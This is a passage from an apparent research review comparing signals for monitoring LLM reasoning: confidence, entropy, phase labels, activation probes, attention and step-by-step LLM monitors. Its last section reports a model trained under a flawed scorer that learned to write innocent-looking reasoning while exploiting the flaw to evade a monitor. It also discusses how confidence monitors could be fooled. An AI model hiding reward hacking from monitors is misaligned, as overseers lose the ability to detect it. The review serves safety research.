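Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used a small neural network to summarize the confidence values in each trace. They sampled 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU). The network received only the last 2,048 values of averaged confidence, with $k = 20$. On new questions from all three benchmarks,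 it distinguished right from wrong traces better than a plain average of those values did.

The network improved as it received more of the trace, and the most informative 64-token windows were those near the end. Much of the signal therefore arrives when the trace is almost over, which is fine for choosing among finished answers but too late for a warning.

To see whether the signal was useful, Liu, Liu and Ran let the 128 traces vote on each answer and weighted the votes by the network's scores:

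| | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Votes weighted by average confidence, least confident 10% removed | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Votes weighted by the network | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

Each test set has 300 questions, so the network gained about two questions over equal votes on GSM8K and MMLU, and about one on MATH. The gain may be small partly because a vote only compares traces for the same question. AUC also compares traces for easy questions with traces for hard ones, so a network that only recognised hard questions would score well on AUC without helping in a vote. Using 128 votes also leaves little room for improvement.

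The signal also depends on the size of the model. On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reading, the network was only modestly better than guessing for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but did much better for a 7-billion-parameter version. Liu, Liu and Ran suggest that some irregularities in the short-window results come from windows that straddle two phases of reasoning, but they didn't test this.

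### When answer entropy rises

Zhao used a simpler feature, whether answer entropy ever rises from one step to the next, without dividing the series into segments. Solutions with a rise were less accurate, and those with two or more were less accurate still. The total fall in entropy over the trace did not predict correctness. The paper reports the accuracy of solutions with and without a rise, from which one can calculate how well a rise would work as an alarm for wrong solutions. If a yes-or-no alarm flags a share $d$ of wrong solutions and a share $f$ of right ones, its AUC is $(1 + d - f)/2$.

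| Model and problems | Wrong solutions flagged | Right solutions flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 38% | 20% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,319 from GSM8K | 56% | 29% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 84% | 56% | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 77% | 44% | 0.67 |

The first row corrects a slip in the paper, which describes 42 flagged solutions as right when its reported accuracies imply that they are wrong. The gap between Qwen's accuracy on the 300 problems (63%) and on the full set (about 90%) is harder to resolve. A random sample would almost never differ that much from the full set, so the settings or the scoring probably changed between the two runs.

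Methods that used less compute did about as well as the entropy rule. When Zhao kept the 74% of answers that each method ranked highest, 68.8% were correct with the entropy rule and 65.6% with a rule that favored short solutions. A vote among three complete solutions reached 70.6% accuracy and used about 830 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,500 for the entropy rule.

### Phases labelled from the text

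If phases help a monitor at all, phase labels taken from the text should help, because they avoid the errors of segmenting by confidence. The labels in *ReasonOps* predict correctness with an AUC of 0.701. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested whether such labels can also give a warning. They asked five models whether any choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables satisfies the formula. They then used fixed text patterns to label every sentence as planning, assigning values, checking, backtracking, giving the answer or other.

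From these labels, Sourav and Balwani calculated how common each kind of sentence was, how often a model returned to a recent pattern, and how varied its transitions were. They set alarm thresholds for each model on half of the problems and tested them on the rest. For formulas that can be satisfied, the results were:

| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
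| Llama 3 8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo 2 13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.7% | none |

Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that they don't report how many correct traces the alarm flagged. The percentages alone therefore can't show how useful the alarm is.

For formulas that can't be satisfied, the phase labels separated right from wrong traces well once the whole trace was available, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.91 even after the researchers removed features that reveal the answer. When they used only the sentences before the answer, the AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, so the labels gave almost no warning of these failures.

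Sourav and Balwani compared right and wrong traces from the same model for three models. Backtracking was more common in the wrong traces of all three, while the differences in checking and transitions varied. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, backtracking made up 3.9% of sentences in wrong traces and 2.1% in right ones, or about 1.6 sentences compared with 0.8 in traces of about 41 sentences. A monitor that relied on this difference would have to detect single sentences of backtracking, and phases that short are the hardest for a hidden Markov model to find.

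Text can also show what kind of mistake the model is making. When the formulas had no solution, the largest Llama model often kept checking possible solutions instead of looking for a contradiction. A prompt that told it to split the problem into cases and search for contradictions raised its accuracy on a set of such formulas from 13.3% to 85.0%, while a general request to try again gave 10.0%. A confidence score alone would probably not have been enough to identify that remedy. The researchers used the known answers to choose which traces to retry, so the experiment tested the remedy but not a monitor's ability to detect the mistake.

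### Following activations and attention

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared text with activations for predicting whether a reasoning model was about to give a harmful response. The study tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Three other language models judged the written reasoning, and a small classifier called a probe used the activations.

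| Monitor | AUC across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Language models reading the reasoning | 0.66–0.88 |
| Probe on the activations of one token | 0.71–0.93 |
| Probe on activations pooled over all tokens | 0.93–0.97 |

The pooled probe beat the language models by a wide margin, but it had some advantages. It used activations from the prompt as well as the reasoning, and it learned from labeled examples. The same automated classifier of harmful responses labeled both the training and test data, so the probe could learn that classifier's biases, while the language models could not. Probes that used the same kind of pooling but were trained on labels from existing datasets had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.97.

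Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tracked the probe's score across tokens and calculated features such as its trend, its variability and the differences between thirds of the reasoning. A confidence series can be summarised in the same way, but the probe's score is a richer signal. The probe alone had an AUC below 0.70 in 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In those 34, the features raised AUC by 0.217 on average.

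Part of that gain may have little to do with time. On one dataset, the probe's AUC for a Gemma model was 0.31, meaning it ranked most pairs of cases the wrong way round. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.69 without any information about how they changed over time. Adding the features and new training data from the same dataset raised the AUC to 0.93.

Activations were much less useful for detecting mathematical errors. The probes reached 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. With the features added, predictions were almost at their best after 5% of the reasoning. The paper interprets this as instability that appears almost immediately. But few models will have made the decisive mistake by then, so the classifier may instead be recognising difficult questions. If so, an operator could not use its alarms to find where the reasoning went wrong.

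Attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, provides another signal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, used it to distinguish four states: direct answering, effective reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. Their classifier uses three numbers:

1. the trend in how attention is divided between the prompt and the generated text
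2. the similarity of attention to words that occur in both
3. the logarithm of the number of tokens so far

Averaged over five models, it identified 89.8% of the states correctly. Each label applies to a complete trace, though, so these states aren't phases. A trace could include planning, computing, checking and backtracking, and still be labeled effective reflection. The labels are also closely tied to the source of the questions. The direct answers came mostly from school problems, the effective reflection from difficult science questions, and much of the rest from attacks that provoke endless output. Testing a classifier that used only the length would show how much the two attention measures contribute.

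Zhang and colleagues found warning signs before loops began. In one group of successful attacks, the classifier gave the two harmful states a combined probability of 50% after 75 tokens on average, while repetition started after 994. They don't give false-alarm rates for this threshold alongside these times. This kind of monitor also needs the model's attention weights, which outside users of a closed model can't access.

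### Reading every step

The most direct alternative to confidence segments is a language model that reads the reasoning as it appears. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split reasoning traces into steps at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if there were none. At each step, the monitor received the question and all the reasoning so far, and decided whether the new step contained one of six kinds of error, such as a miscalculation, a loop or a departure from the question.

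They tested it on 600 flawed traces, 400 of which came from deliberate attacks. The monitor found the first bad step in 92% of them. The best competitor, a reward model trained to score steps of mathematical solutions, found it in 74%. The monitor did worst on logical fallacies, at 77%. With an open model of 35 billion parameters as the reader, it scored 90% overall.

Unlike many of the studies above, this one reports false alarms. Its monitor stopped 2.1% of correct traces on one benchmark and 5.8% on another. Its reference labels are also unusually reliable. Three annotators agreed closely on where the first error occurred (κ = 0.89), whereas annotators in *AlphaDiana* reached only 0.47 when they labelled steps by function. The start of an error may therefore be a better target for a change-point algorithm than the start of a phase.

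Confidence takes less computation to monitor than text. If a trace has 100 steps of 100 tokens, a monitor that rereads everything at each step processes about 505,000 tokens. Storing its earlier computations avoids most of that work, but it still has to generate a verdict 100 times. The confidence values require no extra computation, so they suit the low-compute first stage of the two-stage alarm described earlier.

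### Which figures can be compared?

The results in this table cover several tasks, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean a better signal than a lower number in another.

| Signal | Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and answer uncertainty | Grünefeld and colleagues | rank right answers above wrong ones, GSM8K | AUC 0.73–0.81 |
| Rises in answer entropy | Zhao | flag wrong answers, GSM8K and MATH-500 | AUC 0.59–0.67 |
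| Labelled text | Sourav and Balwani | flag wrong answers early, satisfiable formulas | 36–80% caught, false alarms unknown |
| Text read by language models | Chrabąszcz and colleagues | predict harmful responses | AUC 0.66–0.88 |
| Pooled activations | Chrabąszcz and colleagues | predict harmful responses | AUC 0.93–0.97 |
| Pooled activations | Chrabąszcz and colleagues | predict wrong answers, MATH | AUC 0.66–0.76 |
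| Attention | Zhang and colleagues | identify one of four states | 89.8% correct |
| Text read step by step | Wang, Zhou and colleagues | find the first bad step | 92% correct |

The 92% is how often a monitor finds an error in a trace known to contain one, while the 89.8% is how often a classifier chooses the right label out of four. The two figures are not comparable, and neither can be converted into an AUC. The AUCs for wrong answers are not directly comparable either, because they come from different models and problems. The table directly compares text and activations only for harmful responses.

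Grünefeld and colleagues offer one rough comparison between uncertainty and the model's internal computation. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, their uncertainty series, which had no detected segments, reached an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.702 in an earlier study that analysed the model's computation graph. The results come from separate studies, but they suggest that a simple uncertainty series can compete with a much more complicated method on school mathematics.

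### What the text leaves out

The best argument for using a signal other than text is that written reasoning can omit what drives the answer. Anwar and colleagues show how training can cause this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult math problems with a flawed scorer that accepted any negative number as correct, and they also rewarded the model when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. The model learned to write a genuine-looking solution and then exploit the scoring flaw when it gave its answer. In other experiments, the reasoning became misleading even though training put no pressure on the reasoning itself.

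Activations can reveal some information that is missing from the text. In the study by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, between 3% and 12% of traces had reasoning that looked safe but led to a harmful response. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their monitors caught about 40% of these cases. This result doesn't carry over to confidence, which contains only part of the information in the activations.

No study described here shows that confidence segments recover what the text omits, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next word it will write, so if the model writes an innocent-looking solution, the series largely describes that solution. Answer entropy seems more promising, but it might not distinguish a planned exploit from an easy question. A model that plans from the start to exploit a flaw might give the same answer whenever a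 monitor interrupts it. Its answer entropy would then stay low throughout, as it does on an easy question, with no drop for CUSUM to find.

Training could also make confidence misleading. Zhao suggests studying models trained to make answer entropy fall steadily whether or not the answer is right. Such a model would pass Zhao's test for rising entropy on every trace, even when its answer is wrong.
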